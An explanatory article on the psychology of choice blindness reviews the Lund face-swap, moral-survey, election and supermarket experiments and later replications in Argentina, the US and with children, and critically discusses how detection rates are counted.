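# Choice blindness and people defending opinions they never gave

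## What is choice blindness, and how was it first shown?

Choice blindness is a finding from experimental psychology that people often fail to notice when someone secretly replaces a choice they have just made. A group at Lund University in Sweden named it and in 2005 published the best-known demonstration, which used photographs of faces and a card trick.

The experimenter shows a participant two photographs of women and asks which she finds more attractive. She looks for a few seconds and points to one. He lays both pictures face down, then slides her the one she rejected. She picks it up without noticing the switch. When he asks why she preferred this face, she says she likes the earrings, although the woman she chose wasn't wearing any. They then move on to the next pair.

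Choice blindness occurs when a person accepts a swapped choice or answer as their own and does not report the swap. A trial with such a swap is called a swapped trial here (the papers call it a manipulated trial, or M-trial). Despite the word "blindness", this definition includes participants who noticed the swap and kept quiet, because they would have behaved in the same way as those who missed it. Some definitions are stronger and include what went on in the participant's mind. *This is the person you selected* (Sauerland, 2014) defines choice blindness as a difficulty in detecting changes to one's earlier choice, together with a tendency to confabulate arguments for the option one did not choose.

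Three other terms recur in this literature. An attitude is a person's evaluation of an issue, a person or a thing, and researchers usually measure it with a rating. Liking one face more than another is a simple case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) defines introspection as a means of learning about one's own current or very recent mental states. People generally suppose that nobody else can learn about their mental states in this way, though philosophers do not agree on what introspection consists of. Confabulation is giving a false account of one's own mind or past without intending to deceive. Doctors see it in patients with memory disorders, who fill gaps in their memory with plausible inventions and believe them. The woman with the photograph seems to be introspecting when she mentions the earrings. If she means what she says, she is confabulating, because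 earrings cannot have been her reason for choosing a face that had none.

### Why a false reason is hard to prove

Psychologists distrusted people's explanations of their own choices long before the first choice blindness experiment. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. On their account, someone who easily explains why she likes a thing may not be drawing on any memory of how she came to like it. Instead, she applies a general theory of what makes people like things and names a plausible cause. Her answer is sometimes right, because the plausible cause is sometimes the real one, but a well-informed stranger might have given the same answer.

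Their stockings experiment is the piece of evidence that people remember. Under the guise of a consumer survey, interviewers invited 52 passers-by to look at four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row, say which was the best quality, and explain the choice. The four pairs were identical. People nevertheless chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned its position. When the interviewers asked outright whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the person asking. (Nisbett and Wilson came upon the effect by accident, having tried and failed to influence people with the smell of the garments.)

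The four-to-one ratio describes the shoppers as a group and cannot show why any one of them chose a particular pair. Some would have picked the right-hand pair wherever it was placed, and the data do not identify them. A shopper could insist that the fabric felt finer to her, and perhaps it did. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that people in their experiments may often have been correct in saying that something else mattered more than the factor under study. They also conceded that in a case like the stockings, people might have denied the influence of position to avoid looking foolish.

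Philosophers still disagree about the stockings example. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics wrongly fault people for not knowing what caused a decision process, when introspection could at most acquaint them with the process itself. A shopper might accurately report that she compared the fabrics and judged one smoother, without knowing that its place in the row made it seem so. The objection does not make her an authority on why she chose, but it limits what the example can prove about introspection.

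Nisbett and Wilson had also proposed a general test, in which researchers give outsiders a description of the situation, ask them to predict how participants would react, and compare the predictions with the participants' own reports. If the participants do no better than the outsiders, they show no sign of having private information. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, write that this line of research stalled in the 1980s because nobody could separate all the influences on the two sets of reports. A further obstacle, they add, is that a doctor can check a memory-disorder patient's bizarre explanation against the facts, whereas a healthy person's reason for preferring a face is modest and plausible, with nothing to check it against. Hall and Johansson (2009), in *Choice Blindness*, an essay for *New Scientist*, express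 the everyday version of the problem with the retort "who are you to say what my reasons are?"

After a swap, the experimenter still doesn't know why the participant liked the face she pointed at, but he doesn't need to. The central argument for the method in Johansson's doctoral thesis, *Choice Blindness* (2006), is that with only two options, the experimenter knows for certain which one the participant wanted, so he also knows that she is now explaining a choice she never made. This is proof about one person on one occasion, which the stocking study could not provide.

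Swapping the faces shows that a participant's reason is false only when the reason names something found in the second face and missing from the one she chose. If she pointed at a blonde woman and then says she chose her for her dark hair, that reason cannot be true. If she says "she has a nice face," she is explaining a choice she did not make, but the same words might have been true of her original choice.

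### The 2005 face study

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, recruited 120 students and non-students, 70 of them women, with an average age of 26. The cover story, that the experimenters were interested in choice and facial attractiveness, was true but incomplete. Each participant chose between the faces in 15 pairs of greyscale photographs of women. The experimenter asked for reasons on six of the pairs, and participants knew that he would ask but not when. On three of the six, always the seventh, tenth and fourteenth pairs shown, he swapped the chosen face for the other one.

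To swap the photographs, the experimenter hides a second card showing the other face behind each one, so a picture of face B sits behind face A. When the participant points at A, the experimenter lays the pictures face down and slides the hidden B towards her, while the sleeve of his moving arm covers the A card. She picks up B, and he immediately asks why she chose it. About two seconds pass between the pictures going down and her picking up the card. The team took advice from a magician, but the experimenter fumbled the trick with two participants, who saw straight away how it worked. The researchers excluded them from the analysis, leaving 118 people and 354 swaps.

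The researchers varied how long each group could look at a pair and how alike the faces in its swapped pairs were. Participants had two seconds, five seconds, or as long as they liked. Independent raters had scored the pairs for similarity from 1 (very dissimilar) to 10 (very similar). The more similar set averaged 5.7 and the less similar set 3.4.

Participants gave some sign of detecting the swap, either as it happened or while explaining their choice, on 46 of the 354 occasions, or 13%. The researchers counted any indication that something had gone wrong with the choice as concurrent detection, even if the participant did not say that the pictures had been switched. Participants detected more swaps when they had unlimited time to view the faces, but did no better with five seconds than with two. Even in the most favourable condition, with unlimited time and less similar faces, they detected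 no more than 27% of the swaps concurrently.

The similarity of the faces made no difference to the overall detection rate, so the swaps did not depend on near-identical faces. The two sets were not very far apart on the similarity scale, however, so a larger difference might still have an effect.

### Two counts of the same swaps

After the last pair, the experimenter interviewed each participant, which produced a second, larger figure. He began with open questions, asking what she thought of the experiment, whether she had found anything odd about it, and whether she had noticed anything strange about the pictures. If she still voiced no suspicion, he described an imaginary experiment in which someone secretly switches the chosen faces, and asked whether she would notice. Then he told every participant what had really happened and asked whether they had noticed anything like it. Those who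 said yes could go through the pictures they had "chosen" and pick out the ones they thought he had swapped.

Correctly picking out a swapped picture counted as retrospective detection, meaning that the person reported or identified the swap only when asked afterwards. Johansson and colleagues were lenient and still counted the swap if the person also wrongly picked pictures that hadn't been swapped, labelling this "possible" retrospective detection.

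Adding all of this to the concurrent detections brings the total to at most 26% of the 354 swaps. That total includes the 13% that people revealed unprompted, as well as those they reported only after direct questions or, finally, after hearing about the trick. Roughly half of all the detections came to light only in the interview, and the way the interviewer asked made a great difference. The researchers report that they would have registered only one retrospective detection if he had stopped after the opening question about anything odd.

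The larger figure could be too high or too low. A person who has just learned about the swaps may pick the right card by luck or hindsight, which inflates the count, but someone embarrassed about not speaking up earlier may still say nothing, which lowers it.

Later writers quote different counts. Hall and Johansson write that participants were blind to the mismatch in 75% of trials, a figure that takes all detections into account. Sauerland states that participants were blind to 308 of the 354 swaps, or 87%, which excludes only the concurrent detections. Both figures are arithmetically correct, but a reader who meets them separately could easily think they come from different experiments.

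Johansson and colleagues also argue that 26% overestimates how often unsuspecting people notice a swap, because someone who catches one becomes watchful and is more likely to catch the next. When they excluded every trial that followed a participant's first detection, the overall detection rate fell significantly.

Before the card study, the same team had run three smaller experiments on a computer that swapped the two pictures as the participant moved the cursor towards her choice. With abstract patterns, 20 participants detected 19% of the swaps. With women's faces, 22 participants detected 32%, or 20% after the correction for earlier detections. With men's faces, 18 participants detected 37%, or 29% corrected, and eye-tracking showed that they had looked at the pictures both before and after choosing. When Johansson and colleagues repeated the card version in their 2006 paper, with 80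 new participants, a different set of faces and four seconds of viewing, participants detected 27.5% of the swaps in total. The detection rate is similar across these variations, though all the results came from one laboratory and the computer samples were small.

### Would people expect to notice?

When asked in the interview about the imaginary experiment, 84% said that they would have noticed such a switch. Johansson and colleagues call this "choice blindness blindness". Many of them showed surprise or even disbelief when they learned that it had just happened to them. In the computer experiments, the figure was about 87%.

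The percentage covers only the participants who had noticed none of their three swaps, by the researchers' criteria, not all 120. Anyone who had already voiced a suspicion was not asked the question. Hall and Johansson later wrote more loosely that between 80 and 90 per cent of "people" believed they would have noticed, which leaves out this restriction. The figure is a poor estimate of how many people in general believe they would notice a swap, since it excludes those whose confidence might have been justified. But it is a rather good measure of overconfidence, because the participants who said they would notice had, as far as anyone could tell, just failed to do so.

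### Not reporting, not noticing, not preferring

The 2005 data directly establish only that participants did not report a swap. Whether they noticed it, and whether they already had a settled preference between the faces, are separate questions.

Johansson and colleagues inferred that participants had not noticed the swap if they still answered "no" after hearing exactly how the trick worked. This assumes that those participants answered truthfully, and there is a decent argument that they did. Johansson points out that a participant who was hiding her knowledge would have had to declare confidently that she would spot a swap, then feign surprise, and then lie in response to a direct question. By the time of his thesis, the group had classified around 790 swaps from around 470 participants as undetected, and he finds it unlikely that the group misclassified all of them.

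That is probably right, but the argument only counts against the idea that everybody noticed. Some people may have noticed at the time and said nothing (covert detection), and others may have had a faint sense that something was off and let it pass. Later experimenters tested these possibilities with measures that do not rely on speech. The original team deliberately relied on what participants said unprompted. They accepted that a forced-choice question after each trial would probably have turned up more detections, but replied that people are not questioned this way about their choices in ordinary life.

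Accepting the wrong card does not show that a participant lacked a firm preference. Participants judged each pair only once, so the experiment did not measure whether they would have picked the same face again. A participant with a firm preference might never have compared the picture in her hand with the one she pointed at, or the new picture might have overwritten her memory of the old one. Johansson and colleagues take these possible explanations from research on change blindness, the failure to spot large changes in a scene, after which they named choice blindness. They say that their experiment cannot decide between the explanations. In his thesis, Johansson goes further and suggests that participants may never have had a well-specified intention to choose one face over the other, although he also declines to draw strong conclusions from the experiments.

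Some of what participants said suggests that they did have a preference to begin with. In a few reports, people holding the picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled, a reason that applied to the face they had originally picked. Johansson and colleagues also had "no doubt" that most participants would have spotted the swaps immediately if the task had been to look for them, though they did not test this. If they were right, most of these people could have remembered which face they picked, and their failure to report the swap is not evidence that they had no preference.

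## Do people defend moral and political answers they never gave?

Opinions about war, immigration or taxes are a harder test of choice blindness than preferences between strangers' faces, because people may have held them for years, argued about them with friends and voted on them. The Lund group secretly altered people's answers on paper surveys in Sweden, and experimenters later repeated the test with voters in Argentina and the United States. In all three countries, people often accepted an altered answer as their own, and many argued for it. Whether this changed their overall view of a party or candidate varied a great deal between experiments.

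### The moral survey

For *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) recruited 160 people, 100 of them women, walking through a park. Each participant rated 12 statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"), with 5 as a neutral midpoint. One group of 81 rated abstract moral principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The other 79 rated issues then prominent in the Swedish media, including government surveillance, Israel's conflict with Hamas, prostitution, and sheltering immigrants whom the government had ordered to leave. The researchers expected people to miss more reversals of the abstract principles, since most people allow exceptions to a principle.

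The survey filled two pages on a clipboard. The researchers had printed reversed versions of some statements on the first page and covered them with a lightly glued slip of paper that carried the originals and blended in with the page. When the participant folded the first page over the back of the clipboard to reach the second, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue there and came off the page. When she turned back to the first page, the reversed statements were next to the ratings she had given to the originals.

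The experimenter then asked her to read three of her answers aloud and explain them. Two of the three statements were now the reverse of the ones she had rated. After she read each one, the experimenter summed up her apparent position in a question ("so you do agree that …?") to make clear what the rating implied.

Suppose a participant gives an 8 to the statement that large-scale government surveillance of email and internet traffic ought to be forbidden as a means of fighting international crime and terrorism, meaning that she is firmly against surveillance. The reversed statement replaces "forbidden" with "permitted", so her unchanged 8 now expresses firm support. Someone with that view would have given the original statement a 2, which means the swap has shifted her apparent position by six points.

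In general, a rating of *r* now means what 10 − *r* meant before, so the person's position on the scale moves by twice the distance between her rating and the midpoint.

| Rating on the page | View of surveillance before the swap | View of surveillance after the swap | Points moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | completely against | completely in favour | 8 |
| 7 | moderately against | moderately in favour | 4 |
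| 5 | neutral | neutral | 0 |
| 2 | strongly in favour | strongly against | 6 |

The researchers dropped 36 of the 320 swapped trials because the answers were neutral and swapping left them unchanged. They dropped another 13 because the trick had failed. In the swapped trials that participants accepted, answers moved by an average of 4.4 points, so people were not just overlooking changes to answers near the middle of the scale.

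Some of the reversed statements were not strict opposites of the originals. One original called it morally "deplorable" to shelter immigrants who were due for deportation, and its reversal called it "commendable". Someone who thinks it is neither can consistently disagree with both. It is much harder to do this with the surveillance pair, but participants corrected that pair about as often as the others, so the inexact opposites probably explain little of the result.

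### How many reversals people caught

As in the face study, Hall and colleagues counted any sign of noticing as a concurrent detection, such as when participants changed their rating or said they must have misread the question the first time. Almost nobody suspected a trick. People who noticed the mismatch blamed themselves, and most of them changed their rating to the exact opposite on the scale.

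Retrospective detections came from an interview after the survey, which again began with open questions and ended with the experimenter revealing the trick. Participants who said they had suspected something had to point out the altered statements. The researchers also tried to make it easy to speak up during the survey. They set no time limit, promised not to judge or argue, and relied on the fact that everyone has ticked the wrong box on a form at some point.

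Participants detected 33.8% of the reversed principles and 48.6% of the reversed current issues at the time. Retrospective detections raised the totals to 44.4% and 50.0%, or 47.2% overall. (The published figures for retrospective detection are slightly inconsistent.) People accepted slightly more than half of the reversals. They detected a larger share than participants in the 2005 face study, who detected at most 26% of the swaps.

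Accounts of this experiment usually cite 69%, the share of participants who accepted at least one of their two reversals. That figure is higher than the share of reversals accepted, because each person had two chances to miss one. Someone who corrects one reversal and accepts the other still counts toward the 69%. If the odds of missing each reversal are roughly even, about three people in four will miss at least one of two.

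### Arguing for the opposite view

A participant could accept a reversed statement because she had misread one word, and then defend her original opinion. To find out how often this happened, Hall and colleagues transcribed the explanations and removed the experimenter's words and any explicit mention of the rating's direction. Three independent raters, who did not know the original answers, then placed each explanation on the 9-point scale.

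The researchers counted an explanation as supporting the reversed position only if all three raters agreed that it did. By this standard, 53% of participants argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Explanations mostly supported the original position when the answer was unaltered, and they supported the reversed position about as often when participants had accepted a reversal.

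The strength of the arguments shifted too. For accepted reversals, the raters' estimates correlated at 0.71 with the position now shown on the page, compared with 0.59 for unaltered answers. People who hadn't noticed the reversal argued more forcefully when the position shown was more extreme, even though they had originally chosen the opposite side. They must have understood the reversed statement to do this, so misreading is a poor explanation for most of these cases.

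The experimenters offered no arguments, so participants had to supply their own. Lars Hall, who led the study, told Scientific American that he did not feel they had exposed or fooled anyone, and that the result showed "how open and flexible people can actually be". The transcripts show that people could quickly argue for the other side, but this may not show openness, since someone can argue well for a position without believing it.

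### Strong answers and political involvement

The more strongly participants agreed or disagreed with a statement, the more likely they were to correct its reversal. The correlation was modest for abstract principles (0.25) and larger for current issues (0.45). Participants still missed 31.4% of the reversals at the ends of the scale, where the swap turned complete agreement into complete disagreement.

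People who said their moral opinions were generally strong were no better at catching reversals than anyone else. Politically active participants detected more reversals concurrently if they were rating current issues than if they were rating abstract principles. Once Hall and colleagues accounted for this, concurrent detection no longer differed between issues and principles. They had expected abstract principles to be easier to reverse, but this was true at most of the politically active. Strandberg, Hall, Johansson and colleagues altered three political answers from each of 118 people. They remark that little is known about what disposes people to correct such changes.

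### A Swedish election

Shortly before Sweden's 2010 general election, the group tested whether altered answers could together lead people to change political sides (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013, *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*). They recruited 162 people in Malmö and Lund, excluding anyone who did not plan to vote or had already voted by post. The trick failed with two, leaving 113 participants with altered answers and 47 in a control group.

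Participants first marked their voting intention on a 100-millimetre line that ran from certain support for the Social Democrats and Greens to certain support for the conservative bloc, with undecided in the middle. They then rated 12 statements on issues that divided the two blocs, such as raising petrol taxes and bringing back the wealth tax.

While she did this, the experimenter watched her marks and secretly filled in a second copy of the answer sheet with answers that favoured the other bloc. He hid this adhesive-backed sheet beneath his notebook. When she handed over her survey, he briefly laid the notebook on it, and the false answers stuck on top of hers. On average, he altered 6.8 of the 12 answers, each by about 36 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale. He chose the size of each change by eye to make the whole sheet look believable.

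Participants explained about four of the altered answers each and corrected 22% of those. Roughly half (47%) corrected none. Those who made corrections said they had misread a question or marked the wrong end of the scale, and only one person suspected that somebody had tampered with her sheet.

Next, the experimenter laid a coloured transparency over the sheet, red for left-wing answers and blue for right-wing ones, and added up the result with the participant. For 92% of the altered group, the total contradicted their stated voting intention (or, if they were undecided, their original answers). All of these people accepted the total as their own. Hall and colleagues point out that this is less surprising than it sounds, because anyone who has just accepted the individual answers and watched the experimenter add them up has little reason to dispute the sum.

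The participant then explained the total and marked her voting intention again. In the altered group, intentions moved 15.9 millimetres on average towards the bloc that the false answers favoured. In the control group, where people discussed their real answers and a real total, intentions moved 1.7 millimetres.

The headline result is that 48% of the altered group, plus or minus 9.2 points, were willing to consider changing sides. Hall and colleagues contrast this with polls from the same period, in which about 10% of the electorate was undecided. Their 48% is a sum of four rather different groups:

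- 10% went from a firm intention to vote for one bloc to a firm intention to vote for the other.
- 19% began with a definite intention and ended up undecided.
- 6% began undecided and ended up with a definite intention.
- 12% were undecided both before and after.

(These add up to 47%, presumably because of rounding.) On these figures, 18% of the altered group were undecided before the experimenter changed any answers, which is already well above the 10% in the polls. Another 29% left the bloc they had initially supported, but only about a third of them switched to the other one. That is still a large effect for a few minutes' conversation in which nobody tried to persuade them.

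Those who moved had been somewhat less certain at the start, averaging 34 on a scale from 0 to 50, against 40.5 for those who did not move. About half of those whom the altered total did not influence told the experimenter that they had a settled ideological identity or had always voted a certain way. Some were relieved to learn about the trick, including one who said, "I'm not a social democrat after all!"

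### No change of vote in Argentina

Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the Swedish experiment before Argentina's 2015 presidential runoff between Daniel Scioli of the governing party and Mauricio Macri of the opposition. Argentine parties do not fit neatly on a left-right scale, so they chose 12 statements that divided supporters of the outgoing government from its critics.

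Three magicians posing as political researchers interviewed 56 people on the streets of Buenos Aires. Participants explained 131 altered answers and detected 40% of them. As in Sweden, those who noticed something wrong took it for their own mistake. The magicians then showed each participant a total that favoured the candidate that participant opposed. No participant who had named a candidate switched to the other. People said they felt too strongly to vote for the other side, or that the questions had missed what mattered to them.

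The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If Argentines had switched at the Swedish rate of 10%, five or six of the 56 would have done so. The two teams asked about voting differently, which may explain part of the difference. Swedes marked a point on a line, so they could show weaker support by marking nearer the middle. Argentines named a candidate, and someone whose support had only weakened would still name the same one. But this cannot explain why no Argentine switched sides completely.

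The second experiment ran online, and 3,106 people finished it. The computer showed each of them four of their answers again, and for 2,472 people it had altered two of the four. On a scale from 0 to 100, an altered answer that had been above 50 became 40, and one that had been below 50 became 60. Participants rated their confidence in each answer and then said whether they would like to change it. If a participant wanted to change an altered answer, Rieznik and colleagues counted the alteration as detected.

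By this measure, participants missed 55% of the alterations. They also asked to change about 7% of the unaltered answers, so a few of the apparent detections were probably second thoughts or slips. At the end, the programme displayed a message, in deliberately impressive jargon, saying that participants' opinions were closer to those of the candidate they did not intend to vote for. Only 5% of the people with altered answers then changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of the control group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

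Detection depended partly on the topic. Government supporters were better at spotting altered statements about social programmes and the distribution of wealth, while opposition voters were better at spotting altered accusations of government corruption. Rieznik and colleagues conclude that each camp has a core of beliefs that is hard to tamper with. This fits what the Argentines in the street said about questions that had missed the point. It also suggests that reversing half a dozen of a person's peripheral opinions may give them no reason to vote differently.

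In the online experiment, 816 people detected neither alteration, and 60% of them were less confident in the two altered answers than in the two real ones. The gap remained when the researchers compared altered answers with real ones at a similar point on the scale, with average confidence of 74.2 for the undetected alterations and 80.4 for the real answers. Rieznik and colleagues call this "unconscious detection of self-deception" and propose that a separate mechanism in the brain monitors the explanations we give ourselves. Simpler explanations could also account for the drop in confidence. People may feel less sure about a statement they disagree with, whoever they think gave the answer. They may also have consciously suspected a change and not mentioned it.

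### Making American voters look moderate

In *Depolarizing American voters*, Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020) pushed people to the middle, rather than to the opposite side as in the experiments in Sweden and Argentina. In the week of the first 2016 presidential debate, the researchers asked people in and around New York to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, such as courage, trustworthiness and experience. For each trait, participants marked a line with Clinton's picture at one end and Trump's at the other.

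Most of the final sample of 122 were students, and 89% planned to vote for Clinton. The researchers used the same kind of sticky answer sheet as in Sweden to move an average of 8.5 answers towards the midpoint for each of the 69 people in the experimental group. Some of these landed in the middle 30% of the line, which the researchers labelled "open-minded". Participants explained about three altered answers each and corrected 12% of them.

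On a line between Trump and Clinton, one man rated Clinton as more experienced, with a mark 94% of the way to her end. When he was shown a mark at 59% instead, he explained that both candidates were experienced, Trump in business and Clinton in office. The researchers then showed each participant a total that was mostly "open-minded" and asked why that might be. Of these participants, 94% justified the total. In the control group, 90% justified their real totals.

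A second experiment, run online a few days before the election, included more Trump supporters. The computer moved five answers towards the middle for each of 405 participants, then asked them to check all 12 answers, on the pretext that question order might have affected them. This time people corrected 41% of the alterations. Clinton supporters and Trump supporters corrected about the same number (2.3 and 2.4 out of five), and similar shares of both (71% and 73%) justified the false total in writing. This is the best evidence so far that neither side in American politics is more prone to choice blindness than the other, although the whole sample, including the control group, contained only 75 Trump supporters, compared with 234 Clinton supporters.

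Strandberg and colleagues offer several explanations for the jump from 12% to 41%. People know that websites malfunction, but they don't expect marks on paper to move. The online participants were also told to check their answers, which may have made them more alert, and they did not have to defend individual answers aloud. The election was also nearer, so more of them may have made up their minds.

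The false answers did not affect people's overall opinions of the candidates in either experiment. The New York participants who had just explained their open-mindedness still saw as large a gap in competence between Clinton and Trump as the control group did. In the online experiment, Trump and Clinton supporters still favoured their own candidate.

The researchers acknowledge that the label probably helped. Most people like being called open-minded, and they might have resisted if the same total had been labelled "wishy-washy". A sceptic could add that a move from 94% to 59% still leaves a person on Clinton's side of the line, so the man who called both candidates experienced had taken back very little.

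### Religious beliefs

McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested for choice blindness about religion in three studies, reported in *I once was blind*. They reversed people's answers to questions such as whether there is life after death and whether religion is a force for good in the world. A substantial portion of participants endorsed the reversed answers and gave reasons for them. Religious participants were no less likely than atheists to detect the changes.

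The false answers also shifted the religious attitudes that McKay and colleagues measured afterwards in the direction of the reversal. Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, was above 1. Psychologists conventionally call anything above 0.8 large. The American experiments found no comparable effect on overall opinions of the candidates. A judgement of Clinton or Trump may depend on much more than a dozen traits, while a general attitude to religion is closer to the sort of question that McKay and colleagues had altered.

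### How big a change, and to what?

Nobody has yet separated the effect of an opinion's strength from the effect of the size of the change. In the moral survey, a reversal moved a 9 much further than a 6, so people with extreme views may have caught more reversals just because theirs were bigger. The Argentine web experiment has the same problem, since changing an answer to 40 moved a 100 further than a 60. In the Swedish election study, participants corrected large and small alterations about equally often, which suggests that size matters little. But the experimenter chose each alteration to look plausible on that participant's sheet, which may have hidden the effect of size.

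The ratings are also a poor measure of how much a person cared. Someone can agree completely that petrol taxes should go up and rarely think about the subject. The moral survey and the election study asked participants how strong or certain their views were in general, or how engaged they were, but not how much each issue mattered to them. Neither study found that these self-descriptions predicted who would correct an answer. Hall and colleagues suggest asking about each issue, so that researchers can alter answers on the ones people care about most and make the false total more persuasive. The Argentine results give some reason to expect the opposite, because people might be more likely to notice those alterations.

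None of the election experiments measured votes. The Swedish participants marked their second voting intention minutes after hearing that their own answers favoured the other bloc. The experimenter then explained the trick to all of them, as research ethics requires, so researchers could have learned little from how they voted afterwards. Hall and colleagues accept that voting intentions in the last weeks before an election are generally reliable, so most participants probably voted as they had first said they would. In a later experiment, *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) found that altered answers could shift opinions on political issues for at least a week, but a changed opinion on an issue does not necessarily change a vote.

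## When do people notice that their answer was swapped?

Detection rates in choice blindness experiments range from about 10% to more than 80%. Some of this spread comes from what people are choosing between and how well they know the options, but a large part comes from how researchers count detections.

### Jam and tea in a supermarket

Faces might be a special case, because people take in a face as a whole and may struggle to put the difference between two of them into words. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, therefore tried the swap on taste and smell. They set up a stall in a supermarket in Lund, posed as consultants checking the quality of the shop's jam and tea, and recruited 180 customers aged 16 to 80. (They lost three to recording problems.)

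The researchers had glued small containers together in pairs, bottom to bottom, and wrapped paper around the join so that each pair looked like a single jar. One end might hold cinnamon-apple jam and the other grapefruit. A second jar held the same two jams the other way up. A shopper tasted a spoonful from the first jar and rated it. While one experimenter talked to her, the other screwed the lid back on and turned the jar upside down while putting it back on the table. They repeated this with the second jar. The shopper then said which jam she preferred, tasted from that jar again and explained why she liked it better. Because both jars were now upside down, she was tasting and praising the jam she had just rejected.

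Each shopper made one choice between jams and one between teas, and the researchers swapped the products in only one of those choices. Other people had already rated how similar the two products in each pair were, from 1 (very different) to 10 (very similar). The most similar jams were blackcurrant and blueberry (5.1), and the least similar were cinnamon-apple and grapefruit (4.0). For the teas, the most similar were apple pie and honey (4.7), and the least similar were mango and Pernod, which tastes of aniseed (3.25). The researchers left out pairs more alike than these because people had caught very few swaps between them in pilot tests.

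Shoppers objected immediately to 14.4% of the jam swaps and 13.8% of the tea swaps. They reported another 6.2% and 6.9% in the interview afterwards, before or after the researchers explained the trick. Hall and colleagues also counted cases in which a shopper accepted the product but said that it seemed stronger, weaker or sweeter the second time. These "sensory-change" detections added 12.4% for jam and 11.5% for tea, bringing both totals to about a third. A second spoonful of the same jam can taste a little different, so some of these remarks may have had nothing to do with the swap.

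Even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam, or mango and Pernod tea, shoppers noticed no more than a fifth of the swaps at the time and fewer than half by all three measures together. They rated the products as fairly easy to tell apart, with averages of 7.3 for jam and 8.0 for tea on a 10-point scale from very difficult to very easy. Ratings from those who had missed a swap did not differ significantly from ratings by those who had tasted the right product. Missing a swap did not lower their confidence in the choice either. However, the ratings of difficulty are self-reports, and a blind test might have shown that shoppers were worse at telling the products apart than they thought.

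### How similar the options are

The evidence is mixed on whether a swap between two similar things is harder to notice. In the supermarket study, people caught significantly more swaps in the least similar pair than in the most similar one, for both jam and tea, while the pair in between did not differ clearly from either. In the 2005 face study, similarity made no difference to the overall detection rate. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues, 2014) tested a wider gap in similarity than either study. Some school pupils chose between two very similar chairs (rated 8.1 out of 10 for similarity) and others between two rather different ones (4.1). Similarity had no detectable effect, but only nine of the 87 pupils objected to the swap at the time, so the study could have revealed only a very large difference.

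How closely people look may matter as much as how alike the options are. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) showed 60 Chinese students 15 pairs of sad faces and 15 pairs of neutral ones, and swapped the chosen face in three pairs of each kind. The sad pairs were, on average, as similar as the neutral pairs. The students detected 34.4% of the swaps between neutral faces but only 17.8% of those between sad faces. Those who mentioned fewer facial features when explaining their choices of sad faces also tended to miss more of the sad swaps. Wang and colleagues suggest that people find sad faces less attractive and so take in less detail. The difference in detection is large, but this explanation is tentative because they had not planned the analysis of facial features in advance. Detection did not differ between happy and neutral faces.

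### Familiar things and firm preferences

Children notice most swaps when the options are chocolates. Somerville and McGowan (2016), in *Can chocolate cure blindness?*, tested children aged 8 to 12, first with women's faces and then with chocolates. With faces, the children showed choice blindness much as adults do, but with chocolates only 10–20% of them failed to notice the swap. Both tests used the same age group, so age cannot explain why the children did so much better with chocolates.

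The experiment only partly supports the obvious explanation, that children have firm preferences about chocolate and none about strangers' faces. Children who said they were fonder of chocolate in general were more likely to notice a swap, but the strength of their preference for one chocolate over another made no difference. Perhaps children who love chocolate pay attention to which piece they get. Somerville and McGowan propose that choice blindness is an error people make early in developing a preference, which would explain why it fades with experience.

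In the supermarket study, people who noticed a jam swap had rated the two jams further apart than people who didn't, but this was not true of tea. In the moral survey in the Swedish park, people corrected reversed answers more often when their original answers were stronger. Confidence may also help. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2016 experiment in which people who were more confident in a decision were more likely to detect a change to it.

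### Choices that matter

Giving people a stake in their choice has done little to help them notice a swap. Several researchers have tried it in response to a common objection, that participants don't care which jam they tasted. Hall and colleagues promised half of their shoppers the product they chose as a gift. This made no difference for jam. For tea, shoppers who expected a gift detected fewer swaps (19.6%) than those who didn't (46.3%), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The researchers suspect that shoppers without a gift claimed some detections they had not made. Somerville and McGowan likewise found that children were no better at noticing swaps when they would really receive the chocolate.

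Sauerland and colleagues tried to make the choice matter more to pupils at a German secondary school. Pupils aged 11 to 16 chose on a computer between pairs of chairs, blackboards, T-shirts, vending machines and wall colours. The researchers told about half of them that the headmaster would use their answers to decide on changes to the school. The fourth pair was chairs, which a separate group of pupils had rated as the most important of these items. After each pupil chose a chair, the computer showed them the one they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Among pupils told about the headmaster, 11.1% objected at the time, compared with 9.5% of the others. After a questionnaire at the end, the figures were 57.8% and 54.8%.

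The researchers then tested 117 children aged 7 to 10, in person, with small toys. The experimenter asked either a question meant to be personal, which of two toys the child liked better, or a factual one, such as which animal was faster or which food was sweeter. The older children caught 62.9% of the swaps on the personal questions and 51.6% on the factual ones. The younger children caught 50.9% on both. When they repeated the comparison with novelty erasers, the older children did better on the factual questions and the younger ones on the personal questions. The type of question had no consistent effect, and children may not care more about which plastic animal they like than about which one is faster.

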